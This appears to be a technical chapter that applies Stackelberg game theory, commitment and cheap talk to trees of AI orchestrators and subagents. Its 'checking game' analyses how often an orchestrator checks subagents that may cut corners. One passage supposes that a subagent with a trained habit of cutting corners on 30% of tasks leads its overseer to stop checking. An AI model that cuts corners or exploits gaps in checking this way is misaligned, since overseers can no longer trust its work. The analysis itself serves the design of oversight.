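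In the chain of three, the slopes determine how much agents 1 and 2 take. When agent 2 takes one more unit, agent 3 gives up half a unit, so the unit value falls by only a half. Agent 2 therefore expands until 24 − Q = q₂/2. When agent 1 takes one more unit, agent 2 gives up half a unit and agent 3 gives up a quarter, so the unit value falls by only a quarter and agent 1 expands until 24 − Q = q₁/4. The unit value is 3, so agent 2 takes 6 units and agent 1 takes 12, as before.

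With curved payoffs the slopes vary, and deeper trees require higher derivatives. Agent 2's equation contains the slope of agent 3's response. To predict agent 2, agent 1 has to differentiate that equation, which brings in the rate at which agent 3's slope changes, a second derivative. A fourth layer would bring in third derivatives. Khan and colleagues keep the slopes and set all the higher derivatives to zero, which they call a quasi-policy approximation. It is exact when payoffs are quadratic and constraints are linear, as in the compute game, and the program then needs only one full step. Otherwise, they expect the approximation to be good when the higher derivatives are small compared with the slopes.

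The program starts with a guess and improves it by an inexact version of Newton's method, replacing the equations with a linear approximation around the current guess, solving that and moving towards the solution. The error is the size of the amount by which the guess fails to satisfy the equations. The convergence theorem involves three constants. D limits the inverse of the matrix of approximate derivatives, C limits how fast the true derivatives change from place to place, and δ limits the gap between the true and approximate derivatives. If Dδ is below 1, then:

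- while the error is above (1 − Dδ)/(D²C), a suitable step reduces it by at least a fixed amount;
- once it is below that level, each full step multiplies it by at most (1 + Dδ)/2.

With Dδ = 0.2, for example, each step in the second phase removes at least 40% of the remaining error, so ten steps leave less than 1% of the error at the start of that phase.

This guarantee covers only solving the approximated equations, and it doesn't limit how far the solution lies from a true equilibrium. Zero derivatives also show at most that small changes can't improve a plan, so a much better plan may exist elsewhere. The method doesn't handle inequality constraints, so it couldn't yet include a rule that an agent may use at most 8 units. It also needs a formula for every agent's payoff and plans made of numbers that can be varied smoothly. Neither is available for a language model that reads a task message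 and writes code.

### Merging vehicles and guarding robots

Khan and colleagues tested the program on a simulated road with a convoy of three vehicles, numbered 1, 2 and 4, and a fourth, vehicle 3, trying to merge from a curved ramp. Each vehicle wanted to follow its path, keep a steady speed, avoid hard acceleration and turning, and not hit anything. Vehicle 1 also wanted to stay a certain distance ahead of vehicle 3. The plans covered ten steps of half a second. Only the arrows differed between the four versions:

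| Who leads whom | Where vehicle 3 merges |
| :- | :- |
| Nobody | Ahead of vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 2, which leads 4; vehicle 3 is a peer of all three | Ahead of vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 2 and 3; 2 leads 4 | Behind vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 3, which leads 2, which leads 4 | Behind vehicle 1 |

When vehicle 1 leads vehicle 3, vehicle 1 accelerates and vehicle 3 falls in behind it. When vehicle 1 doesn't lead vehicle 3, it drives more cautiously and lets vehicle 3 go first, even if it leads the rest of the convoy. No vehicles collided in any version. A separate test ran one hierarchy from ten random starting positions, and the error shrank steadily and then exponentially, as the theorem predicts.

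The second test used three real ground robots. A pursuer tried to reach a target while avoiding a guard, the guard tried to keep the two apart, and the target headed for a goal while staying near the guard. The guard was a leader, but the paper is inconsistent about its follower, which is the target in the text, the pursuer in the formal definition, and both in a caption. The program ran 93 times and took 13.6 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Each plan had ten steps of a tenth of a second, so the program was comfortably fast enough to replan at every step.

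The robot test shows more about speed than about leadership, because Khan and colleagues didn't run the same chase without a leader for comparison. It also didn't test whether a commitment would hold. One program computed the plans for all three robots, and the robots carried them out, so none could respond in its own way to what the guard had announced. The program also kept replacing the plans, so the guard was never bound to the later steps of any plan.

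### When peers have more than one equilibrium

Khan and colleagues assume that the agents below a leader have a single best response. A lone follower has more than one only when its best options tie, and a small margin usually breaks the tie. Two peers, however, can have several equilibria without any ties. Each may strictly prefer its current action given what the other does, even when the pair is in the wrong equilibrium.

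*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) shows the effect in a small game. The leader has two actions and commits to playing the second with probability ρ. Two followers then choose simultaneously. One pair of follower actions is an equilibrium for every ρ, and it gives each follower 2 and the leader 5 + 5ρ. Another pair gives each follower 1/2 and the leader 1. If one follower alone switches from this second pair, it gets 1 − ρ, so the pair is also an equilibrium once ρ reaches 1/2.

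An optimistic leader assumes that the followers will settle on the equilibrium it prefers, so it sets ρ = 1 and expects 10. A pessimistic leader assumes the worst equilibrium and keeps ρ below 1/2. Its payoff can get arbitrarily close to 7.5 but never reach it, because at exactly 1/2 the payoff drops to 1. The pessimist is worried about miscoordination rather than disobedience. Both followers would be better off in the leader's preferred equilibrium, but each may stay put because it expects the other to.

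This also explains why von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee fails even with one leader. In Coniglio and colleagues' game, the leader gets 10 in a Nash equilibrium when all three players choose simultaneously. A leader with one follower could commit to its part of that equilibrium, perhaps adjusted slightly, and be fairly sure of the payoff. With two followers, the bad equilibrium survives any small change to ρ = 1. To eliminate it, the leader has to lower ρ below 1/2 and accept less than 7.5.

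The gap between the payoffs an optimistic and a pessimistic leader expect has no upper limit. In a second game by Coniglio and colleagues, which has a parameter μ that can be arbitrarily large, the followers always have one equilibrium and have a second only when ρ is exactly 1/2. An optimistic leader aims for the second and expects 2μ, while a pessimistic leader sets ρ = 1 and gets μ. If the optimistic leader misses 1/2 even slightly, it gets about (1 + μ)/2. For μ = 100, the pessimistic leader gets 100, while the optimistic leader expects 200 but gets about 50 if it misses slightly.

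Peers in an agent tree face the same kind of problem when they must agree on something the orchestrator left open, such as the format of a shared file. The reactive rule in the compute game also creates this problem. If one peer ignores the rule, agent 1 uses up the remaining capacity, and the other peer gets nothing whether or not it complies. So there is also an equilibrium in which both peers ignore the rule and all three agents earn zero.

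When a leader has two or more followers, giving them private instructions drawn from a joint distribution can be strictly better for the leader than letting them find a Nash equilibrium, as Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti point out in *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*. Such instructions add nothing when there is only one follower. An orchestrator that writes a separate task message to each subagent can include the instructions in those messages, but they work only if each subagent expects the others to follow theirs.

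### How hard the leader's problem becomes

With one follower, linear programs find the leader's best commitment quickly. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) showed that the problem becomes NP-hard when there are two followers who play a Nash equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the leader even a reasonable fraction of the best payoff.

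In their proof, the leader has only one action, so it has nothing to decide. They use an existing construction to turn a logical formula into a game between the two followers. The game always has one poor equilibrium, in which both followers play their last action. It has better ones only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The leader gets a high payoff in the better equilibria and a tiny one in the poor equilibrium, so anyone who could even roughly estimate the leader's payoff could tell whether the formula is satisfiable, which is a standard hard problem. The difficulty therefore comes from predicting what the two followers will do. Basilico and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a leader can safely ignore one of its own actions, so removing such actions first is not a general shortcut.

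Coniglio and colleagues collected the known results for leaders that can randomise:

| Followers | Optimistic leader | Pessimistic leader |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Two, using definite actions only | Fast | NP-hard |
| Three or more, using definite actions only | Fast | NP-hard, also to approximate |
| Two or more, free to randomise | NP-hard, also to approximate | NP-hard, also to approximate |

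"Fast" means in polynomial time relative to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Six agents with ten actions each have a million combinations. If followers do not randomize their actions, an optimistic leader's problem is tractable but finding a safe policy is hard, which is unfortunate for anyone who hopes to use commitments for oversight.

Basilico and colleagues note that the leader's problem is hard if followers choose one at a time, as in a chain, but can be solved in polynomial time if they follow correlated private instructions. This is a second argument for an orchestrator to tell each subagent what to do, rather than only announce a policy and let the subagents work out their own responses.

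The exact methods of Basilico and colleagues can solve small games. With one leader and two followers, they handled random games with up to nine actions per player. With three followers and five actions each, the average time was about 22 minutes. In the random games they could solve, the leader's pessimistic payoff was usually not far below its optimistic one. The worst cases constructed above therefore show what can go wrong, but give little indication of how often it does.

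### Two leaders for one agent

In a tree, each agent has one direct leader. Some systems break that rule, for example when two orchestrators send work to the same subagent, and these systems may have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

*An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2014) discusses an example that Jong-Shi Pang and Masao Fukushima published in 2005. In a version with orchestrators, two leaders assign the same subagent x₁ and x₂ days of work, each between 0 and 1. The subagent has one day and spends any spare time, y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), on maintenance. Leader 1 regards maintenance as waste and wants to minimize x₁/2 + y. Leader 2 values maintenance and wants to maximize x₂/2 + y.

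Leader 1's best choice is to fill exactly the time that leader 2 leaves free, so x₁ = 1 − x₂. Leader 2 does best by assigning either nothing, which gets it 1 − x₁, or a full day, which gets it 1/2. It therefore assigns nothing when x₁ is below 1/2 and a full day when x₁ is above 1/2. If leader 2 assigns nothing, leader 1 assigns a full day. Leader 2 then also assigns a full day, leader 1 responds by assigning nothing, and leader 2 goes back to assigning nothing. At x₁ = 1/2, leader 2 is indifferent between the two, but leader 1 wouldn't stay at 1/2 in response to either, so no pair of definite assignments is stable.

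If the leaders may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which leader 1 assigns half a day of work, leader 2 assigns either nothing or a full day with equal probability, and the subagent responds to the actual assignments. But half the time, the subagent receives a day and a half of work to do in one day.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag proved that an equilibrium in definite actions exists if each leader's objective is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the leaders' own choices and has a potential, meaning that a single function tracks every leader's gain or loss when it changes its own choice. The second depends on the follower's response and is the same for all leaders. Under mild further conditions, such as continuous objectives and a bounded range of choices, minimising the sum of the potential and the shared part gives an equilibrium. If leader 2 in the example also regarded maintenance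 as waste, it would assign a full day, leader 1 would assign nothing, and neither would want to change. Two orchestrators can thus share a subagent if they value its response in the same way, even when they care about other things differently.

Leaders might also negotiate a joint commitment. In the model by Castiglioni and colleagues, several leaders agree on a correlated plan, and any leader can opt out and become a follower. There is always an agreement that no leader gains by leaving. The leaders can, for instance, adopt a correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game and keep to it no matter who drops out. But such an agreement may not exist if the leaders who remain after a departure must always pick a new plan that is efficient for themselves. In one game with three leaders, each of the first two would then get 2 by being the only one to leave, but no outcome gives the two of them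 more than 3 in total, so under any agreement among all three, at least one of those two would gain by leaving.

Even separate trees, in which no follower has two leaders, may lack an equilibrium in definite actions. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) analyses leaders that have their own followers and choose simultaneously with one another, such as governments that regulate domestic energy producers and trade with other governments. Even with two leaders, one follower each and bounded choices, deciding whether an equilibrium in definite actions exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP-hard in the standard ranking of difficulty. With one follower per leader and bounded choices, there is always an equilibrium in which the leaders randomise. If even one leader's choices are unbounded, deciding whether any equilibrium exists is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The reason is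 that a leader's payoff, once it includes the follower's reaction, can have several peaks, so a small change by one leader may make another jump from one peak to the next. The paper also cites Robert Jeroslow's 1985 result that each further round of sequential choice raises the difficulty by another level, even when all the payoffs and constraints are linear.

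## What happens when the leader can go back on its word

Suppose the orchestrator in the checking game announces a checking rate of 0.30, but nothing holds it to that rate. If the subagent believes the announcement, it works properly. Each check would then lower the orchestrator's payoff by 2 without changing the subagent's work, so the orchestrator stops checking and gets 10 per task instead of 9.4. The subagent can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement. This returns them to the simultaneous game, where the orchestrator checks a quarter of the time, the subagent cuts corners a third of the time, and the orchestrator averages 6.67 per task.

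The orchestrator would be better off if it couldn't break its word. Breaking its word to a trusting subagent would raise its payoff by 0.6 per task, but being able to do so lowers its payoff by 2.73. Announcing a higher checking rate doesn't help, because the orchestrator has the same reason to skip the check whatever rate it announces.

### Leaders that cheat

A leader can still benefit from a promise it won't keep if the followers believe the promise. Hämäläinen and Leppänen's *Cheap talk and cooperation in Stackelberg games* describes two methods from Raimo Hämäläinen's 1981 analysis of such leaders. In "second-play cheating", the leader announces the policy it would choose if it were bound, waits for the followers to respond, and then switches to its best policy given their response. In "general cheating", the leader chooses its announcement so that the followers' response brings it as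 close as possible to its ideal outcome.

The two methods give very different results in the shared-compute game, where a unit is worth 24 minus the total number of units that the three agents use. Agent 1 leads two peers. If it announces 12 units, trusting peers use 4 each. Agent 1 would then earn 48 by keeping its word, but 64 by cutting back to 8 units. With general cheating, it announces 24 units. Trusting peers then use nothing, and agent 1 uses 12 units and earns 144, the most any agent can earn in this game.

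The peers also earn more under second-play cheating than under an honest leader. Agent 1 uses 4 units fewer than it announced, so each unit is worth 8 instead of 4, and each peer earns 32 instead of 16. Even so, a peer shouldn't believe the announcement. If one peer trusts agent 1 and uses 4 units, the other can use 10, knowing that agent 1 will cut back further, to 5. The sceptical peer then earns 50, while the trusting one earns 20.

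Economists know this problem best from a 1977 model of inflation by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Deissenberg and Alvarez Gonzalez, in *Cheating for the Common Good in a Macroeconomic Policy Game*, rework the model so that the announcement and the action are separate choices. The government announces an inflation rate, the private sector forecasts inflation, and the government then sets the actual rate. Both dislike inflation, but the government also dislikes unemployment and the private sector also dislikes wrong forecasts. In the version below, unemployment is 5.5% when the forecast is right, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. Payoffs are losses written as negative numbers, so a payoff closer to zero is better.

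| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Government's payoff | Private sector's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The government binds itself to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | −15.13 | 0 |
| Both choose simultaneously | 5.5 | 5.5 | −30.25 | −15.13 |
| The private sector ignores the announcement and leads | 0 | 2.75 | −7.56 | −7.56 |
| The private sector believes the most profitable lie | −5.5 | 0 | 0 | −15.13 |
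| The private sector believes a milder lie | −2.75 | 0 | −3.78 | −3.78 |

In the last row, the government announces that prices will fall by 2.75% and then keeps them stable. Both sides do better than if the private sector had ignored the announcement. Deissenberg and Alvarez Gonzalez conclude that the private sector can have good reason to act as if it believed a government it knows is lying.

But the government has an incentive to abandon the milder lie, just as it would an honest promise. Once the private sector expects prices to fall by 2.75%, the government would rather set inflation at 1.375% than at zero. Doing so raises its own payoff to −1.89 and lowers the private sector's to −9.45, which is worse than the private sector would get by ignoring the announcement. The private sector has to trust the government to lie only moderately, and it has no reason to in a single round. Deissenberg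 and Alvarez Gonzalez therefore turn to repeated play to sustain the arrangement.

### Whoever chooses last is the follower

If followers ignore the announcement, the outcome depends on what the leader knows when it makes its real choice. If agent 1 in the compute game can revise its 12 units but cannot see how much its peers are using, the three agents are in effect choosing simultaneously, even if they act at different times. Each then uses 6 units and earns 36.

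Suppose that agent 1 can revise its amount after seeing what the peers have fixed. It will use half of what they leave, so the peers can predict its choice. If they use q₂ and q₃ units, agent 1 uses (24 − q₂ − q₃)/2, and the value of each unit is also (24 − q₂ − q₃)/2. Peer 2 earns q₂(24 − q₂ − q₃)/2, which is highest at q₂ = (24 − q₃)/2. Peer 3 reasons in the same way, so each peer uses 8 units and agent 1 uses 4. The peers earn 32 each and agent 1 earns 16.

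| Agent 1's position | Units used | Agent 1's payoff | Each peer's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bound before the peers choose | 12, 4, 4 | 48 | 16 |
| Free to revise, but cannot see the peers' choices | 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Free to revise after seeing the peers' choices | 4, 8, 8 | 16 | 32 |

Agent 1 loses 12 when it can no longer bind itself and another 20 when it can also react. In a contest over a shared resource, an orchestrator that waits for its subagents' results and then adapts puts itself in the follower's position, even though waiting may seem like a way to stay in control.

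The peers don't gain from this reversal either, compared with choosing simultaneously. Each expands because agent 1 will cut back in response, but since every peer does this, each ends up with 32 instead of 36. A single follower facing agent 1 would gain from taking the lead, earning 72 instead of the 64 it would earn if both chose simultaneously.

Hämäläinen and Leppänen recommend that a follower that ignores the talk act as the leader and take the other side's best response into account. In their repeated laboratory games, many followers cooperated instead. This advice depends on the leader reacting noticeably to what this follower does. Deissenberg and Alvarez Gonzalez point out that if there are many small followers, and each takes the leader's action as given, the outcome is the Nash equilibrium.

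A subagent can also become the leader in the checking game without planning to. Suppose training has left a model with a fixed habit of cutting corners on 30% of tasks, and the orchestrator knows this rate from past evaluations. The orchestrator averages 7 if it doesn't check and 6.8 if it does, so it never checks, and the subagent averages 3.6 instead of 3. The subagent does best with a rate just under one third, where its average payoff approaches 3.67. The habit works as a binding commitment because the subagent can't change it and the orchestrator responds to it.

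### Which agents in a chain can bind themselves

In a chain of three agents, the top agent leads the middle one, which leads the bottom one. Either of the upper two may be unable to bind itself. Suppose that such an agent stays free to revise its amount until the agent directly below it has chosen, so that those two in effect choose simultaneously. The compute game then has four possible outcomes:

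| Who can bind itself | Units used (top, middle, bottom) | Top agent's payoff | Middle agent's payoff | Bottom agent's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both upper agents | 12, 6, 3 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| The top agent only | 12, 4, 4 | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| The middle agent only | 8, 8, 4 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Neither | 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The top agent does best when it can commit and the middle agent cannot. The first two rows repeat the chain and the leader over two peers. When the middle agent can commit, it expands by more than the bottom agent cuts back, which lowers the top agent's payoff by 12.

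The top agent also gains less from committing when the middle agent can commit. Committing raises the top agent's payoff by 12 if the middle agent cannot commit, but by only 4 if it can. Being able to commit raises the middle agent's payoff by 2 when the top agent is bound. When the top agent isn't bound, the same ability lowers the middle agent's payoff by 4, because the two upper agents then both expand at the bottom agent's expense and crowd each other.

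That last result depends on timing. In the third row, the top agent settles on an amount before the bottom agent chooses, so it still leads the bottom agent. If it stays free to change its amount until the bottom agent has chosen too, it becomes a peer of both. The payoffs are then 23.04, 46.08 and 23.04 from top to bottom, and the middle agent gains a lot from its commitment. If the top agent waits until it has seen both of the other amounts, it becomes the last agent in the chain and earns 9, while the middle agent earns 36 and the bottom agent 18. So the later the top agent settles on an amount, the less it earns: 32 in the third row, then 23.04, then 9.

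Whether a top agent should want a middle agent that can commit depends on the payoffs. Here the agents compete for the same resource, and the middle agent's power comes partly at the top agent's expense, so the top agent should prefer a middle agent that can't commit. It should prefer one that can if the middle agent plays the checking game with the bottom agent and the top agent relies on the work. In that case, a middle agent that can bind itself to a checking rate of 0.30 sends the top agent only good work, while one that can't sends it undetected bad work on one task in four. Someone designing a tree of agents might therefore want middle agents to be able to bind themselves to checking rules, but not to claims on shared resources.

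### When an announcement is enough

Some promises need no enforcement. Suppose an orchestrator and a subagent each write part of a dataset, and the parts are useful only if both are in the same format, JSON or CSV. The orchestrator slightly prefers JSON, and the subagent slightly prefers CSV. The orchestrator's payoff is listed first.

| | Subagent uses JSON | Subagent uses CSV |
| :- | :- | :- |
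| **Orchestrator uses JSON** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Orchestrator uses CSV** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one for each format. In a third equilibrium, each agent uses its preferred format with probability 2/3, so they choose different formats five times out of nine and each averages a payoff of 2/3. If the orchestrator announces JSON and the subagent believes it, the subagent uses JSON, and the orchestrator does best by using JSON too. The announcement is therefore self-enforcing and gives the orchestrator a payoff of 2, the same as a binding commitment would.

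These payoffs come from an example in *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) about a couple who choose between the opera and a club. Adding a round of talk to such a game doesn't guarantee coordination, because there is still an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message. Lo adds the assumption that a listener who responds to messages at all takes them literally. In the format game, an orchestrator that plans to use CSV wants the subagent to use CSV too, so it never gains by announcing JSON, and the same holds with the formats swapped. The subagent can therefore trust either message. The orchestrator knows this, so it announces the format it prefers and uses it.

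A leader can be useful even if its word is not binding, because a tree of agents has one obvious speaker for each decision. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) studied firms considering entry into a market with room for only one, and mentioned the choice of compatibility standards as a similar problem. With no obvious speaker, because both sides were in the same position, talk improved coordination but could not make it complete if their interests conflicted even slightly.

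A self-enforcing announcement can help the agents settle on one equilibrium among several, but it can't give the leader more than the best of those equilibria does. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) notes that an announced action is self-enforcing exactly when it is part of a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by changing its action alone. In the compute game with two peers, the only self-enforcing announcement is that agent 1 will use 6 units, which gives it the 36 it would get anyway. In the checking game, no announcement of a definite action is self-enforcing. The leader needs a binding commitment to get 48 in the compute game or 9.5 in the checking game.

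### Farrell's test and Aumann's objection

Game theorists disagree about whether followers should always believe a self-enforcing announcement. In 1988 Joseph Farrell argued that they should, because a speaker that expects to be believed will want to do as it said. Robert Aumann disagreed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He thought that the speaker must also want to be believed only if it plans to do as it said. Otherwise, a speaker with other plans would make the same announcement, and followers would learn nothing from it.

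Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Baliga and Morris take the names of the two tests from that paper and define the tests formally. Here, u(a, b) is the speaker's payoff when it plays a and the listener plays b, and r(a) is the listener's best response to a.

- An action a is self-committing (Farrell's test) if u(a, r(a)) > u(a′, r(a)) for every other action a′ of the speaker.
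- A game is self-signalling (a strong version of Aumann's test) if u(a, r(a)) > u(a, b) for every action a of the speaker and every action b of the listener other than r(a).

In the first test, the listener's response stays fixed and the speaker considers changing its own action. In the second, the speaker's action stays fixed and the speaker considers which response it would prefer. The format game passes both tests because each agent always prefers that the other match it.

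The tests disagree in another example from Baliga and Morris. Two firms that do business together each decide whether to invest in new software, for instance. Investing costs 90 and returns 100, but only if both firms invest. If one firm invests, the other also gets a side benefit of x, whether or not it invests itself. With x = 1, the payoffs are:

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
| :- | :- | :- |
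| **Firm 1 invests** | 11, 11 | −90, 1 |
| **Firm 1 does not invest** | 1, −90 | 0, 0 |

"I will invest" passes Farrell's test because, if firm 2 believes it and invests, firm 1 gets 11 by investing and 1 by not investing. But it fails Aumann's test, because firm 1 wants firm 2 to invest whether or not firm 1 does. Even if firm 1 planned not to invest, it would announce that it will, in the hope of getting 1 instead of 0. Firm 2 gains 10 by trusting the announcement if it is true and loses 90 if it is false, so it needs to be more than 90% sure that firm 1 will invest before investing itself.

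Lo's method gives Aumann's answer here. Whatever firm 1 plans to do, it never does better by announcing that it won't invest, so "I will invest" is the only announcement left. Firm 2 can't tell from that announcement which plan firm 1 has, so the reasoning stops there and both outcomes remain possible.

Farrell replied that it depends on when the speaker talks. He agreed with Aumann about a speaker that has already chosen its action, since it then wants the most favourable response. But a speaker that hasn't yet chosen can announce the better equilibrium and then act on it. Schlag and Vida (2015) modelled talk about past actions separately from talk about future plans, and report that their predictions confirm the long-standing intuition for Aumann's example. If a subagent can't verify either statement, an orchestrator that says "I will move to the new interface" would then deserve more trust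 than one that says "I have already moved".

Baliga and Morris found a way to make the dispute precise, by letting the speaker have private information. In their example, firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5. With the higher cost, it never invests. Without talk, firm 2 would gain 10 with probability 4/5 at best and lose 90 with probability 1/5, an average loss of 10, so neither firm invests. Whether talk helps depends on the sign of x:

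- If x = −1, a firm with high costs doesn't want its partner to invest, so it admits its costs. A firm with low costs says so, and both invest.
- If x = 1, a firm with high costs would also claim to have low ones, because it gets 1 if its partner invests. Firm 2 can't tell the two apart, and there is no investment in any equilibrium.

The change from −1 to 1 raises each firm's payoff from joint investment from 9 to 11, but also makes joint investment impossible to achieve. Whether the firms can achieve it depends on whether a speaker that won't invest would benefit from being believed.

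If everyone knows all the payoffs, Farrell's argument seems reasonable, and Baliga and Morris cite evolutionary models and experimental work in its favour. Aumann's objection is much stronger when the follower has real doubts about whether the leader can or will follow through. For example, an orchestrator that is about to run out of context may promise to integrate a subagent's work and never get to it. A subagent with such doubts can still safely rely on an announcement about file formats, but it should be more careful with a promise that would benefit the orchestrator even if broken.

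A vague announcement can also be credible when a precise one isn't. In another of Lo's examples, a couple would both rather go out than stay at home, but one wants them to end up in the same place and the other wants them to end up in different places. Neither can believe what the other says about where they will go, but they can believe each other about going out, because someone who plans to stay at home wants the other to stay at home too. Under Lo's assumptions about language, talk rules out staying at home and guarantees each of them a payoff of at least 2, compared with 1 if both stay at home.

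### Commitments to a range of actions

A leader can also make a binding commitment that is vague. A permission list, for instance, rules out some actions and leaves the choice among the others open. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) analyse such commitments in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*. The leader first chooses a range of actions from a fixed menu, and the follower sees that range. Both then choose their actions simultaneously, and the leader must stay within its range. If every range on the menu is a single action, this is the ordinary Stackelberg game. If the only range on the menu contains every action, the leader has no commitment at all.

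Their main example has two firms that choose how much to produce. In the version below, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². If the leader produces x, the follower's best response is to produce (1 − x)/1.2 when x is less than 1, and nothing otherwise.

| What the leader can bind itself to | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
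| Any exact amount | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Nothing | 5/11 | 5/11 | 0.124 |
| Either less than 3/2, or 3/2 and more | 3/2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Either the range from 1/8 to 1/3, or everything outside it | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.081 (the worse of two equilibria) |

With full commitment, the leader produces exactly enough to keep the follower out of the market. In the third row, it can only choose between two ranges. If it chooses the lower one, both firms produce 5/11, as they would without commitment. If it chooses the upper one, the follower stays out. The leader would then like to produce less, but 3/2 is the lowest amount in that range, so it overproduces. It still does slightly better than without commitment.

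The result is poor because of where the line between the two ranges falls. If the menu offered "less than 1" and "1 or more", the leader would choose the upper range, produce 1 and earn the full 0.40. In general, when the ranges are intervals and the leader isn't at a simultaneous equilibrium, it ends up at the edge of its range that it is tempted to move towards, so a single well-placed limit is as good as an exact commitment.

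But a limit helps only if it rules out the deviation that tempts the leader. Agent 1 in the compute game is tempted to use less than the 12 units it announced, so a minimum of 12 would secure its payoff of 48, while a maximum of 12 wouldn't help. An orchestrator in the checking game is tempted to check less, so it also needs a minimum. A minimum checking rate of 0.30 gives it a payoff of 9.4, the same as a fixed rate of 0.30. A permission list can make a promise not to act credible, because it removes actions, but it can't make an orchestrator carry out a check.

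Some minimums bind without a rule to enforce them. Bizzotto and colleagues mention several models in which players can later raise an early choice but not lower it. For example, an agent that has already used 12 units of computing capacity can't give them back, so once its peers can see what it has used, it is committed to at least 12 units without having promised anything.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because the leader earns less than it would with no power to commit. Suppose it chooses the range outside 1/8 to 1/3, which includes the normal output of 5/11. The follower may expect it to produce only 1/8, and respond with a large output of about 0.73. The leader's best response would then be about 0.23, which the chosen range excludes. Its best allowed output is 1/8, so the follower's expectation turns out to be correct and the leader earns 0.024. To avoid this, the leader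 chooses the range from 1/8 to 1/3, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081. If the follower instead expected 5/11 from the outer range, the leader could choose that range and earn 0.124, which is the other equilibrium.

In this example, the leader's worst payoff under any possible menu is about 0.064. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the leader can't fall below its lowest payoff from simultaneous play if the menu divides its actions into intervals without gaps or overlaps. The same holds if the leader may decline to commit. The leader is therefore at risk when it has to choose from a menu that someone else drew up and that doesn't divide its actions this way. An orchestrator that can launch only the subagent types a person has defined may well face such a menu.

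How strongly the firms react to each other also matters. In the example, each firm reduces its output by 0.83 for every extra unit from its rival. The product of the two reactions is 0.69, and under some regularity conditions a product above 1/2 is enough for some menu to hurt the leader. In the two-agent compute game, each reaction is 1/2, so the product is 1/4, and no menu can push the leader below its simultaneous payoff.

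Making a commitment more detailed can hurt the leader if it replaces a range in the menu with smaller pieces. For example, the menu in the last row is more detailed than no commitment at all, but it has an equilibrium in which the leader earns about a third less. Adding an option to a menu, by contrast, never creates an equilibrium in which the leader earns less than in all the old ones.

### Revision at a cost

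A commitment can also hold because breaking it carries a penalty. Bizzotto and colleagues cite Henkel (2002) and Caruana and Einav (2008) on players who can revise an announced action but incur a penalty for doing so. In the compute game with two peers, if agent 1 announces q units and the peers respond to that, agent 1 can gain (4/9)(q − 6)² by secretly switching to its best amount. It will keep its word if the penalty for revising is at least that large, so a penalty of F lets it credibly announce up to 6 + 1.5√F units.

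| Cost of revising | Largest credible announcement | Agent 1's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 41.25 |
| 4 | 9 | 45 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 47.25 |
| 16 | 12 | 48 |

A penalty of 4 for breaking its commitment is a quarter of what agent 1 needs for full commitment, but it secures three quarters of the leader's advantage. Agent 1 never incurs the penalty. The first small step away from the simultaneous equilibrium gives agent 1 little reason to go back on its word, while the peers respond to that step in full.

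A weak penalty is less useful in the checking game. Suppose that a random draw tells the orchestrator which tasks to check, and that it incurs a penalty for skipping one of these checks. If the subagent always works properly, skipping a check gains the orchestrator 2. A penalty above 2 therefore makes the announced rate credible, but with a penalty of 1 the orchestrator still wants to skip every check. It can't offer a slightly lower rate instead, because the subagent stops working properly if the rate falls below 1/4.

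Revision may also depend on chance. In *Price leadership, spying, and secret price changes*, a firm that sets its price first can secretly change it with some probability. Suppose that in the compute game, agent 1 gets a chance to revise half the time, and the peers know this but can't see whether it has happened. Agent 1 then does best to announce about 10.3 units, and the peers respond with about 5.1 each. If agent 1 has to keep its word, it earns 35.3, slightly less than in the simultaneous game. If it can revise, it cuts back to 6.9 units and earns 47.0. The average is 41.1, so agent 1 keeps about 43% of the leader's advantage.

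## Whether subordinates can see what the leader has committed to

A leader can be bound to a policy that its followers see imperfectly or not at all. The standard Stackelberg model assumes that the leader moves first and that the follower observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these two assumptions and found that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower observes the move with even a slight error.

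### Bagwell's argument and the reply to it

In Conitzer's game with Up and Down, the leader gets 2 by binding itself to Down, because the follower responds with Right. If both choose simultaneously, it gets 1. Suppose that the leader's choice is still irreversible, but the follower learns of it through a channel that reports the wrong action 1% of the time. An equilibrium in which the leader always plays Down then falls apart in three steps:

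1. The follower expects Down before any report arrives.
2. If the report is "Up", the follower blames the channel, since the leader never plays Up. It therefore plays Right whatever the report.
3. The leader can now switch to Up without affecting the follower's response, and gets 3 instead of 2.

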